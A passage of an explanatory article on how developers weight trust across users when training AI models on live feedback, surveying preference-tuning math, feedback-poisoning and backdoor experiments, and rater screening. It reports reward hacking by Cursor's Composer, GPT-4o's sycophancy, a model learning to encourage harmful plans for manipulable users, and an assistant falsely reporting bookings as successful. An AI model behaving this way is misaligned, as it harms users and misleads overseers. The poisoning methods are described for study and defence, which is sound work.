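# Weighting trust across users when AI models learn from live feedback

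## How do models learn from the people who use them?

Live feedback is any signal from users of a deployed AI system that the developer uses in training. It can be a thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer, a correction in the user's next message, or a programmer undoing a suggested edit. Developers want these signals because they come from real tasks and cost little to collect. But they come from strangers, some of whom are inattentive or wrong, and a few of whom want the system to behave badly. Anyone who trains on live feedback therefore has to weight trust across users, which means deciding how much each person's signals should count.

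### Preference tuning

A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text, so it can answer the same prompt in many ways. Preference tuning makes the answers people prefer more probable. In the classic method, a developer shows someone two answers to the same prompt and records which one they pick. After collecting many choices, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict them by giving each answer to a prompt a score. The language model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. This last step is reinforcement learning (RL), or training by reward, and the whole method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

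Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the choices themselves. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, use a version of it on conversations with a chatbot. For a prompt x, let y⁺ be the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. Let r(y) = log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. So r(y) is positive if training has made the answer likelier. The loss for one choice, which training tries to lower, is

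ℓ = −log σ(β · [r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)])

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant that controls how sharply the loss responds to the gap r(y⁺) − r(y⁻). The loss falls as this gap widens.

The derivative of the loss gives the strength of a single choice's pull on the model, β · σ(−β · gap). At the start of training the gap is zero, so the pull is β/2. It falls towards zero as the model comes to agree with the choice, and rises towards β if the model firmly ranks the two answers the other way round. A rating that contradicts what the model has learned from everyone else can therefore pull nearly twice as hard as a rating on a pair the model has not yet learned to rank. This helps correct the model when the dissenter is right, but it also gives an attacker more influence.

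### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is a deliberate judgement, such as a thumbs-up or a star rating. Developers infer implicit feedback from behaviour. GitHub's *The road to better completions*, about the coding assistant Copilot, reports 20% more "accepted and retained characters" after a model update. Retention matters because a programmer may accept a suggestion just to see it in place and then delete it.

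Cursor, a code editor, offers a simple example of a reward built from behaviour. (SpaceX renamed it Grok Build around the start of December 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*.) Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses a key to accept. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain illustrate the method with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 if the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. This is positive only if p exceeds 25%, so training teaches the model to withhold suggestions that are less likely to be accepted. The real reward is more complicated, but it uses the same acceptances and rejections, from more than 400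 million requests a day. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

The two kinds of feedback overlap in conversation. "Make it shorter" is a deliberate request, but any judgment of the previous answer has to be inferred from it. Jin and colleagues used a language model to sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 26.5% were renewed attempts that carried some feedback, while 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. After the fifth turn of a conversation, renewed attempts with feedback made up 83% of user messages. Users evidently tell chatbots about problems much more often than they express satisfaction.

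A company that hires raters to label data chooses the questions, knows who is answering, and can compare several people's answers to the same question. With live feedback, it loses most of that control. Each user has a different conversation, so two people rarely judge the same answer. One person may hold several accounts, and users may have a stake in how the model turns out that a paid rater does not. In return, the company gains volume, realism and some variety. Jin and colleagues scored datasets on how much their requests differed from one another. Requests from WildChat users scored 0.865, compared with 0.751 for one widely used annotated dataset, but that was only slightly higher than the 0.848 for another.

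### A live loop: Cursor's Composer

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, a model that reads files, runs commands and edits code on a user's instructions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor retrains Composer on its users' reactions.

Cursor serves a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) to people working in its editor, and software on their machines records how they respond. Cursor gathers billions of tokens (word fragments) from these interactions, converts them into rewards, and uses the rewards to update the model's parameters. It then runs the new version through a set of tests, including a benchmark drawn from its own engineers' coding sessions, to check that nothing important has got worse. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new checkpoint to users and repeats the cycle, which takes about five hours.

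The updates are fast because reinforcement learning is easier when the data come from the same version of the model that is being trained, and old data raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even with fresh data, the engineers found the signal noisy enough to need large batches. The five-hour timetable leaves staff little time to investigate doubtful accounts, so any rule about whose signals count has to run more or less automatically. The tests before release help, but they assess the updated model as a whole and cannot show which users' feedback changed it.

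Cursor ran an A/B test of Composer 1.5, serving different versions to different users and comparing the outcomes. Edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delay fell by 10.3%. Cursor's post gives no sample sizes or margins of error. Daily Dose of DS, a teaching site that summarizes the loop, lists kept edits and dissatisfied follow-ups as examples of the rewards used in training. If that is right, the first two results show that training improved the measures it rewarded, which is weaker than showing that the code got better.

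Jackson and colleagues report a failure that shows the risk of giving some examples no weight. Composer often has to call tools, for instance to read a file. Cursor at first discarded any example in which the model had made an invalid call, which gave that example a weight of zero. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, and so escaped the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples. Similarly, if a developer ignored complaints from anyone who seemed angry, training could favour answers that make dissatisfied people angry, because their complaints would no longer count against the model.

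The post does not describe weighting users by trust, and neither do Cursor's other documents. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the same month, describes reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions and does not mention user weighting in its main text. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* covers synthetic tasks and hints that the company inserts to correct particular mistakes. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* is the most relevant. It says that training included trillions of tokens of data on how users interact with codebases and tools, but not whether some users counted for more than others. Neither SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) nor Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* discusses user weighting. Cursor may have defences that it prefers not to publish, since a known rule is easier to game. Although its live loop is one of the best described, these documents do not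 explain how Cursor treats users it has reason to doubt.

### A research version on fixed logs

Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, disclose more about their filters. Their system learns from stored WildChat conversations and does not update while people use it. In the first of their two methods, a model takes an answer that a user was unhappy with and rewrites it based on the user's next message. They then train with DPO, using the rewrite as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one. For requests without a follow-up, the second method uses a reward model to rank 64 candidate answers according to a summary of that user's past preferences.

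The raw signals were poor. Quality filtering raised the rewriting method's gains from 2.5 to 23.4 points on an evaluation based on real users' conversations, and from 3.3 to 17.7 points on standard benchmarks. This is strong evidence that a developer should not train on everything users write, but it is not yet evidence for trusting some users more than others. The filter scored prompts and rewrites rather than users, so a careless person's one good correction could pass it. The researchers had made a cruder choice earlier by keeping only users with enough conversation history and meaningful feedback, which in effect gave everyone else a trust score of zero.

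### Counting every signal equally is already a weighting

A single formula covers these choices. Let

L(θ) = Σᵤ wᵤ · ℓᵤ(θ) / Σᵤ wᵤ

where

- θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts;
- u runs over the sources, meaning whoever or whatever the developer attributes a signal to, such as a user account;
- ℓᵤ(θ) is the average loss over the signals from source u, for example the DPO loss above;
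- wᵤ is the source weight, a number that is zero or greater;
- Σᵤ means "add up over all sources".

Training adjusts the parameters θ to make L(θ) small. Source u's share of the total weight is wᵤ / Σᵤ wᵤ, so a source with wᵤ = 0 has no effect. (Engineers also call the parameters θ "weights", but they are unrelated to the source weights wᵤ.) A loop that uses rewards can likewise multiply each user's contribution to the update by that user's wᵤ.

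Even a developer who distrusts nobody uses some value of wᵤ. Counting every rating once means setting wᵤ = nᵤ, where nᵤ is the number of signals from source u, and counting every user once means setting wᵤ = 1. Suppose one account gives 500 ratings and 500 other accounts give one each. The busy account holds half of the influence (500/1,000) if every rating counts once, but about 0.2% (1/501) if every user counts once, even though the data and the developer's opinion of everyone's honesty are the same in both cases.

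Neither rule is neutral. The per-rating rule lets one very active user outvote many others. The per-user rule reduces that user's influence, but each of those 500 ratings now counts for one five-hundredth of a casual visitor's, even if the active user is a professional who uses the system all day and knows it best. Someone could also get around the per-user rule by spreading the 500 ratings over 500 fake accounts, which would restore their share to half of the total influence. A compromise such as wᵤ = √nᵤ would give the single busy account about 4.3%, though it is hard to say why the square root should be the right choice.

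Averaging rules cause similar trouble elsewhere in training. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* describes a trade-off between averaging a loss per sequence and per token, since a per-token average gives long answers more weight. When Cursor trained Composer 2, it removed a length adjustment because it introduced a bias. It also chose not to rescale rewards by their spread within a group of attempts, because when all the attempts were equally correct, rescaling would hugely magnify trivial differences. Rescaling each user's ratings in this way would carry the same risk for people who rate nearly everything alike.

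Some evidence supports spreading influence widely. Jin and colleagues trained one model on a few interactions from each of 1,268 users and another on a similar amount of data from 10 users, and the first did better on their user-based evaluation. However, the experiment compared datasets rather than weighting rules, and none of the users were trying to cheat.

### Four kinds of bad signal

Careless signals come from people who aren't judging the answer, like someone who taps thumbs-up just to dismiss the rating prompt. If these errors are random, they mostly average out with more data. Mistaken signals are sincere but wrong, as when a user marks down a correct answer because it contradicts a common misconception. More data may not correct these, because many people can share the same mistake.

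A strategic signal misstates what the user thinks to serve that user's interests. Someone who wants shorter answers might rate every long one as terrible, even those they found useful. A malicious signal is meant to cause harm, such as by getting a coding model to recommend an unsafe library. Deliberately steering a model in this way is called feedback poisoning. The line between strategy and malice is not sharp, and a firm whose staff upvote every mention of its product could be doing either.

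The four can look identical to the developer, who sees the same wrong thumbs-down whatever the motive. The motive matters mainly because it predicts what the same source will do next. To make matters harder, some feedback that looks bad is sound. Jin and colleagues list feedback out of line with common expectations among the problems in their data. Yet in their sample of 5,000 users, 84.5% preferred a serious, formal tone and 4.9% a casual, humorous one. A complaint from the smaller group that an answer is too stiff may be unusual, but it is honest.

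Developers have four main ways to limit the effect of bad feedback. Reputation weighting sets a source's weight from its past record. An allowlist lets only approved sources influence training. Anomaly detection flags sources that behave unusually, or accounts that behave suspiciously alike. Robust aggregation combines contributions so that a limited number of bad ones cannot change the result much, whoever sent them.

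## What goes wrong when every user's feedback counts equally?

If every user's feedback counts equally, a few malicious users can teach a model something false. The model can also learn to flatter users from the feedback of many honest people. Most of the evidence about malicious users comes from experiments on small models. The best-documented failure in a widely used product involved no known attacker.

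### What a few hostile users can do

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot meant to learn more about language as it chatted with more people (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). It was soon posting racist messages, and Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours. The company blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" (BBC, *Tay*), but its head of research, Peter Lee, did not say how the attack worked. PCWorld reported a common belief that users told Tay to repeat offensive phrases, which it then added to its vocabulary. Tay may only have parroted the phrases, in which case its training had little to do with the posts. This famous warning about live feedback is therefore weak evidence about how feedback poisoning works.

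*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. It tests whether someone with an ordinary account could plant a false claim in a language model. The attacker can only send prompts and rate the replies, not write training examples. The attacker therefore steers the model into making the false claim some of the time, upvotes it when it appears, and downvotes the normal answer. The claim has to appear only some of the time because nobody can upvote an answer the model never gives, and upvoting one it always gives changes little.

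The researchers mostly trained with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), a form of preference tuning that suits live feedback because it needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer, whereas DPO needs a pair. With r(y), β and σ defined as for DPO, the loss for one rating is

ℓ = 1 − σ(f · β · [r(y) − z])

Here f is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, and z measures how far the model has drifted overall from its starting copy. Lowering the loss makes upvoted answers more likely and downvoted ones less likely. The formula has no term for who gave the rating or whether the answer was true.

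In one experiment, Hillel and colleagues tried to teach a model with 7 billion parameters the false claim that an invented animal exists. They trained it on 200 poisoned examples and 1,800 from a public preference dataset that stood in for ordinary users. The model chose the false claim in 5% of multiple-choice questions before training and in 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the version of the attack.

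False financial news was easier to plant. The untrained model already agreed with it 34% of the time, because small models tend to guess when a question is vague. With 200 poisoned examples in 2,000, agreement rose to 80.7%. With only 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, it was still 73%.

A third experiment trained the model to write code that skips a security check when it connects to a financial service. When 200 of the 2,000 examples were poisoned, the flaw appeared in 60% of the programs the model wrote for open-ended requests.

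One person could give 200 ratings in a few hours, or spread them over fake accounts if the developer counted each user only once.

### Why honest feedback does not drown out the poison

Ten thousand honest ratings may not outweigh a hundred dishonest ones that promote a false claim about the stock market, because someone who rates a recipe or a cover letter gives the model no information about the market. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned examples all push the model in one direction, while the clean ones push it in directions mostly unrelated to the false claim and so do not cancel it.

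A simplified calculation shows why the number of poisoned ratings can matter more than their share. Suppose the developer uses each rating once, in batches of B, and moves the parameters after each batch by η times the average push from its ratings. If gᵢ is the push from rating i, the total movement over the whole run is

Δθ = (η/B) · Σᵢ gᵢ

Adding clean ratings gives the training run more batches, but it doesn't do much to reduce the poisoned ratings' total effect. One hundred poisoned ratings make up about 9% of the data alongside 1,000 clean ones and about 1% alongside 10,000, yet they push the model roughly as far in both cases. The effect varies somewhat because each push depends on what the model has already learned, and most training software rescales the steps. Adding clean ratings would help more if the developer fixed the number of batches in advance, because many of the poisoned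 ratings would then never reach the model.

Limits stated as percentages can therefore seem safer than they are. If a developer with a million ratings caps each account at 0.1% of them, one account can still supply 1,000 ratings, ten times the number that kept the false financial news at 73%.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found the same pattern on a larger scale, although they poisoned documents rather than ratings. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, a kind of hidden behaviour known as a backdoor. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For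 the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The researchers then tried fine-tuning, a later and much smaller stage of training that more closely resembles learning from live feedback. They taught a model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

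These experiments don't show that 250 bad ratings would compromise a commercial chatbot, because the attackers wrote whole training examples, including the model's answers, which a chatbot's users cannot do. Souly and colleagues also tested only a narrow set of backdoors, and did not check whether those planted in the first stage of training would survive the later stages. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, so the effects of old poison may fade in a system that retrains constantly once the attacker stops. However, an attacker with an account can come back.

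Users can also influence training without rating anything. Developers often take prompts from real users, have the model answer them, and let a reward model score the answers. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Human Feedback*, looked for prompts that led to toxic answers with high reward scores, so that training would reinforce those answers. Ten malicious users who supplied 1% of the data raised the toxicity of the model's answers by between 26.5% and 226.9% when a chosen word, such as a politician's name, appeared in the prompt. Without that word, toxicity stayed low. The experiments used models with at most 7 billion parameters, but the same route exists wherever a developer trains on users' prompts. Applying trust weights only to users' ratings would not block it.

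### Why the usual tests notice nothing

Hillel and colleagues tested their poisoned models on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge. When the attacker had direct access to the training data, the poisoned model chose the false claim 97% of the time, but its TinyMMLU score fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. Scores also stayed steady when the attacker had only an ordinary account.

This is because the change was so narrow. TinyMMLU covers the humanities, science and the social sciences, but it has no questions about an animal the researchers made up. To catch the change, a developer would need to ask about the attacker's chosen topic, which the attacker has no reason to reveal. Pre-release tests like Cursor's could catch a broad decline in coding ability, but would be much less likely to catch one unsafe habit in one kind of program.

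Still, the attack looks less alarming outside multiple-choice questions. When the researchers asked open-ended questions about the invented animal or the financial news, the model went back to its original answers in runs with up to 5,000 examples, even when up to 40% were poisoned. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. An attacker who has to supply half of all feedback poses little threat to a large service.

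The effect was also weaker with DPO, at about 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones. KTO produced 51% to 65% on the same kind of multiple-choice question, so Hillel and colleagues seem generous in calling the two methods' results comparable. They used small open models and simulated logs, and could not test whatever filters commercial developers apply.

The insecure code is the most worrying result because it appeared in open-ended answers after only 200 poisoned examples. The researchers suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to give it a new belief. If so, the most exposed systems are those, such as coding agents, that often choose between a safe option and an unsafe one that works equally well.

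### When sincere ratings reward flattery

Excluding every attacker, and everyone who exaggerates their ratings to get their way, would still leave a developer with a problem. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that was sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or good advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

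The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and brought in fresher data. Each change looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes the user ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiment separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

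An example with invented numbers shows how such a shift could happen. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 0.4 points below a frank one, while user ratings score it 0.2 points above. If the main reward has weight a and the ratings have weight b, the flattering answer's overall advantage is 0.2b − 0.4a, so it wins when b is more than twice a. If nearly all users lean slightly towards flattery, changing how much each of them counts will not help, because an average of positive numbers is positive whatever the weights. The developer has to reduce the weight on user ratings as a whole, or measure something else.

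OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem. Its automated tests looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users. The user trial was hardly an independent check, since its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If people upvote flattery during training, they will probably upvote it during a trial too.

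OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI promised to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily. This is sensible, but it has little to do with trusting some people more than others. The same person may enjoy a flattering answer today and regret following it next month, so the developer is choosing which of that person's two opinions to learn from.

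### When only a few users reward the wrong thing

In the GPT-4o case, the model's behaviour changed for everyone, and people noticed within days. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of the problem that would be much harder to notice. The researchers took a safety-trained model with 8 billion parameters and trained it further over several rounds with KTO, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

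In one experiment, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. The researchers made some users "gameable", meaning they rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the harmful plan, while the others rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

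The model could tell gameable users from the rest, so the majority's feedback did not protect the minority. Suppose 2% of users are gameable, a harmful reply earns +1 from them and −1 from anyone else, and a sound reply earns 0 from everybody. A model that gave harmful replies to everyone would average 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, so training would quickly discourage it. A model that gave harmful replies only to the gameable users and sound replies to everyone else would average +0.02, slightly better than always giving sound replies. The other 98% would never see the harmful replies, so they could not mark them down. Clean ratings fail to cancel poisoned ones for much the same reason.

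The researchers wrote the gameable users' backgrounds to suggest they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. But the model also learned to target these users when their backgrounds did not mention gullibility, as long as something else set them apart.

Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity also missed this, showing no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% gameable users. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when those examples made up as much as 75% of the data. A developer relying on the scores could have concluded that the problem was solved.

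Filtering worked somewhat better, but it had a side effect. Williams and colleagues used another language model to remove harmful conversations before training. In a second setting, a booking assistant's tool failed without the user seeing it. Trained on ratings alone, the assistant learned to report that the booking had succeeded. With the filter, it instead learned to talk people out of booking.

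These results depend on simulated users whom the researchers designed to reward bad behaviour, and Williams and colleagues concede that one of their four settings is unrealistic. The experiments show what training can do if such users exist, but not how common they are. However, 2% is a small share, and one person in fifty would plausibly sometimes thank a chatbot for telling them what they wanted to hear.

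These users would also look trustworthy by most measures. They rate honestly and consistently, and they may have used the service for years. A developer could reduce the incentive to manipulate them by lowering their source weights, but that would also give less weight to their complaints, and vulnerable people may have the most serious complaints.

### How much does a reaction reveal?

Inferring satisfaction from what people write next adds another source of error, since the developer may misread even a clear message. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 real conversations from WildChat and LMSYS, a collection from a website where people compare chatbots. They asked a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to find the messages that contained feedback. It found only 36% of them, and 61% of the messages it flagged were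 feedback.

Praise can mislead even when the developer reads it correctly. In WildChat, where people mostly brought everyday tasks, the prompts that led to praise were the highest quality of all. In LMSYS, they were of lower quality on average than randomly chosen prompts. Many came from people trying to get the model to break its safety rules, who praised it when it complied. These people understood what the model had done and sincerely liked it, but the developer does not want more of those harmful answers.

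Liu and colleagues got mixed results when they trained models on these reactions, using KTO to encourage praised answers and discourage criticized ones. One 7-billion-parameter model's score barely changed on a benchmark of short questions. On WildBench, a harder benchmark drawn from real requests, its score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with LMSYS data and to 24.3 with WildChat data. A second model improved on the short questions with both datasets, but clearly improved on WildBench only with WildChat data.

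They also tried learning from the content of the complaints. A stronger model rewrote the disappointing answers after seeing the user's complaint, and the smaller models trained on the rewrites. On WildBench, this did worse in all four comparisons than training on answers the stronger model wrote without seeing the complaint. Jin and colleagues got large gains from a similar method, but mostly after filtering their data for quality, and they used different models and benchmarks.

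### What happens when a model keeps learning from thanks

Most of these experiments cover only one or a few rounds of training. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) followed 127 simulated learners for up to a year. Each was a small language model, with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, that attempted 30 tasks a day. At night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successful. Kongsilp changed the judge to see how this affected the learners.

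Many of the learners worked in a simulated online shop, where the user knew whether the purchase was right. After 14 days, learners that trained only on attempts whose true outcome was good scored 63 out of 100 on a test, compared with 14 for those that did not learn. Learners that judged their own work improved for about a week and then fell to 27.

Kongsilp also built a separate judge that read only the user's request and reaction. When simulated users behaved more like real people, one version of the judge classified warm thanks for a failed attempt as approval. Three of five learners accepted between one and three such failures on their first night, and their scores fell to between 0 and 3. They had largely stopped buying anything and never recovered.

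The next version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result, and ignored the reaction if not. In a test on recorded reactions, the share of give-ups and polite complaints that it mistook for success fell from 15.8% to 1.0%. Four of the five learners that used it scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks. But the check left them only about two lessons a day, while learners that trained on true outcomes got about 20. By day 60 those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though at least 90% of their lessons were sound. Kongsilp does not know why. A learner may need a steady supply of examples, in which case a strict filter itself does some damage.

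Across the 14-day experiments in the shop, learners that trained on a larger share of failures tended to score worse (a rank correlation of −0.81). Kongsilp points out that the correlation is partly circular, since a learner that has already collapsed can produce only failures. The first night is a fairer test because all the learners started from about the same level. Of the 20 learners that used a judge of reactions, seven accepted a failure on the first night, and six of those seven finished with scores between 0 and 3.

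The last experiment was set in customer service for airlines and shops. The simulated customer could see the conversation but not the database in which the agent made its changes. One customer asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights. The agent did not complete the task, but the customer thanked it warmly, and the judge recorded a success with 99% confidence. The judge had read the customer's reaction correctly, but the customer was wrong about what the agent had done. About 80% of the conversations that the judge accepted as lessons were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent.

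For the larger model, the share of test tasks completed fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. Bad feedback was not the only cause, because learners trained on true outcomes also declined, to 13%. The difference is clearest on the airline tasks, where learners trained on true outcomes finished at 35% and those trained on thanks finished at 2%. Each group had only three learners.

These models were tiny by 2026 standards, and all the users were simulated. A model that learns from a few lessons a night is also far more easily damaged by one bad lesson than a service like ChatGPT, with millions of ratings. But more feedback would not fix the customer-service result, because if the customers cannot see the database, they will all make the same mistake.

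### Trusting a person and trusting a verdict

A developer who asks whether to trust a user may be asking whether the user reports their opinions honestly and carefully, or whether a particular verdict is good evidence about the answer. Sincere users cannot report what they did not see, so even a fully trustworthy user can give a verdict that provides no evidence about the answer.

Before any learning took place, Kongsilp compared customers' reactions with the true outcomes in 292 conversations. On retail tasks, the judge found clear approval after 50% of successes and 6% of failures. On airline tasks the pattern reversed, with approval after 6% of successes and 30% of failures. These percentages are rough because the judge found only 34 approvals in total. The same language model played the customer in both cases, so differences in users' sincerity don't explain the reversal. Part of the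 explanation may be that the correct response to some airline requests is to refuse them, and customers seldom thank an agent for following a rule that costs them money.

No single source weight would suit that customer. If wᵤ is high, the agent learns to fail at airline tasks, and if it is zero, the agent loses useful lessons about retail. The developer needs something like wᵤ · vₖ, where wᵤ reflects how honest and careful person u is and vₖ reflects how well people can judge tasks of kind k. A developer could estimate vₖ by checking the true outcomes of a sample of those tasks and measuring how often users' verdicts matched them. That costs money but requires no information about individual users.

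Honest users can even reinforce an attack when they cannot see the damage. The insecure programs in the experiments by Hillel and colleagues fetched the requested data just as well as the secure ones. A programmer who ran one, saw that it worked and kept it would give accurate feedback about whether the code did its job. A system that learns from the edits users keep could then learn to leave out the security check.

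Kongsilp recommends learning from a user's verdict only when the user could check the result, and adding verified outcomes wherever they exist. He also suggests watching what people do later, because a returned purchase or a cancelled booking can reveal a failure that the customer missed. But this later evidence can be slow to arrive. Cursor retrains Composer about every five hours, while a security hole may take months to be discovered.

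## How can raters be scored when several judge the same answer?

Hired raters are easier to score than users because a company can test them and have several judge the same pair of answers. It is still hard to measure how reliable any one rater is.

### Testing raters before they start

For InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI chose them. Candidates flagged text likely to provoke strong negative feelings and ranked several answers to the same prompt. OpenAI's researchers labelled the same material and measured how often each candidate agreed with them. They also gave each candidate's written answers to delicate prompts a score out of 7. They asked which topics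 or cultural groups each candidate felt able to judge, since OpenAI could not legally select contractors by demographic group. The rough cutoffs were 75% agreement and a writing score of 6, but the final choice was subjective.

OpenAI hired a second group of raters from the same vendors without screening them. They agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened raters. There is no sign that the screening test produced a more consistent group, but it may still have served its purpose, which was to find people who notice sensitive content.

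The researchers also checked whether the reward model had merely learned the tastes of the people who trained it. They divided the raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted the new group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for raters they had trained on. Most of what they learned therefore applied to other raters, though all the raters had passed the same test of agreement with OpenAI's researchers.

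Agreement with researchers is an imperfect measure of a rater's accuracy because researchers also make mistakes. In an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Suppose every comparison has one right answer and two people each find it 84% of the time, independently. They will agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.84² + 0.16², or about 73% of the time. A rater who disagrees with a researcher on one comparison in four may therefore be just as accurate as the researcher.

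In the same project, OpenAI dismissed its lowest-performing workers, but leaving out the labels of people with poor agreement rates did not help the reward model. Labels that raters felt unsure about were less useful than confident ones, but including them was still better than omitting them. Taking the majority view of three raters raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but OpenAI usually bought only one label per comparison because it preferred to cover more comparisons.

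More recent projects combine entry requirements with checks during the work. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA collected over 40,000 comparisons from more than 6,400 people. Raters needed a relevant degree to judge science questions and experience as software engineers to judge code. They had to justify every choice in a sentence or two, without using a language model. For the Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), researchers gave every rater ten training tasks and later removed more than 350 people, including some who had pasted in their justifications or seemed to have written them with AI.

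NVIDIA collected three to five ratings per comparison and kept the three that agreed most. Raters used a scale from −3, meaning that the first answer is much better, to +3, meaning that the second is much better. If five people answer −2, −1, 1, 2 and 2, this rule keeps 1, 2 and 2, so the dataset records a clear preference for the second answer even though two of the five preferred the first. The ratings that were kept have a weighted kappa of 0.89. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1.) Wang and colleagues name this filtering as one reason for the high agreement, so the figure is a poor measure of how often the original raters agreed.

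### Hidden questions with known answers

A gold question is one the company already knows the answer to, mixed in with the real work. *EmoBench-UA* (2025), a dataset of emotions in Ukrainian text, shows how strict the rules can be. Raters first had to pass an exam in the same format as the task. Those whose accuracy on hidden gold questions fell below 40% over the last ten pages received a temporary ban and had to retrain. Finishing three pages in a row in under 15 seconds each led to a permanent ban.

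Gold questions are harder to write for preference data, since two careful people may prefer different answers. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that a good gold question needs a clear answer and must look like ordinary work. They suggest using an existing reward model to find candidates, by picking the comparisons where its predicted preference is furthest from 50–50. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model matched the human label in over 90% of the tenth of comparisons where it was most confident.

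In an experiment with 90 people, they compared realistic gold questions with instructed ones, which tell the rater which option to select. For each type, they separated raters who got every gold question right from those who missed at least one, and measured both groups' accuracy on the remaining work. The gap between the groups was wider with the realistic questions. This makes sense because a careless rater can spot an instruction without reading anything else. Instructed questions are still used. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) placed three among every 30 posts and excluded anyone who failed two.

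Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend a few dozen to a hundred gold questions, partly because raters can attack a system that has too few. If the same questions keep reappearing, raters who compare notes can work out which ones are gold questions. A rater who hands the work to a chatbot is harder to catch, since questions that are easy for a reward model are probably easy for a chatbot too. For this reason, *Whose Assessment of Distress?* also blocked known browser agents and flagged copying.

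Easy questions also measure attention better than judgement. Someone may get every obvious case right and still be poor at close calls, the cases where a company most needs human raters.

### Combining votes when accuracy is known

Suppose that a comparison has one right answer, A or B, and that the company knows how often each rater is right. If raters make their mistakes independently, Bayes' rule gives the odds in favour of A:

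log [P(A) / P(B)] = log (π_A / π_B) + Σᵤ sᵤ · log [pᵤ / (1 − pᵤ)]

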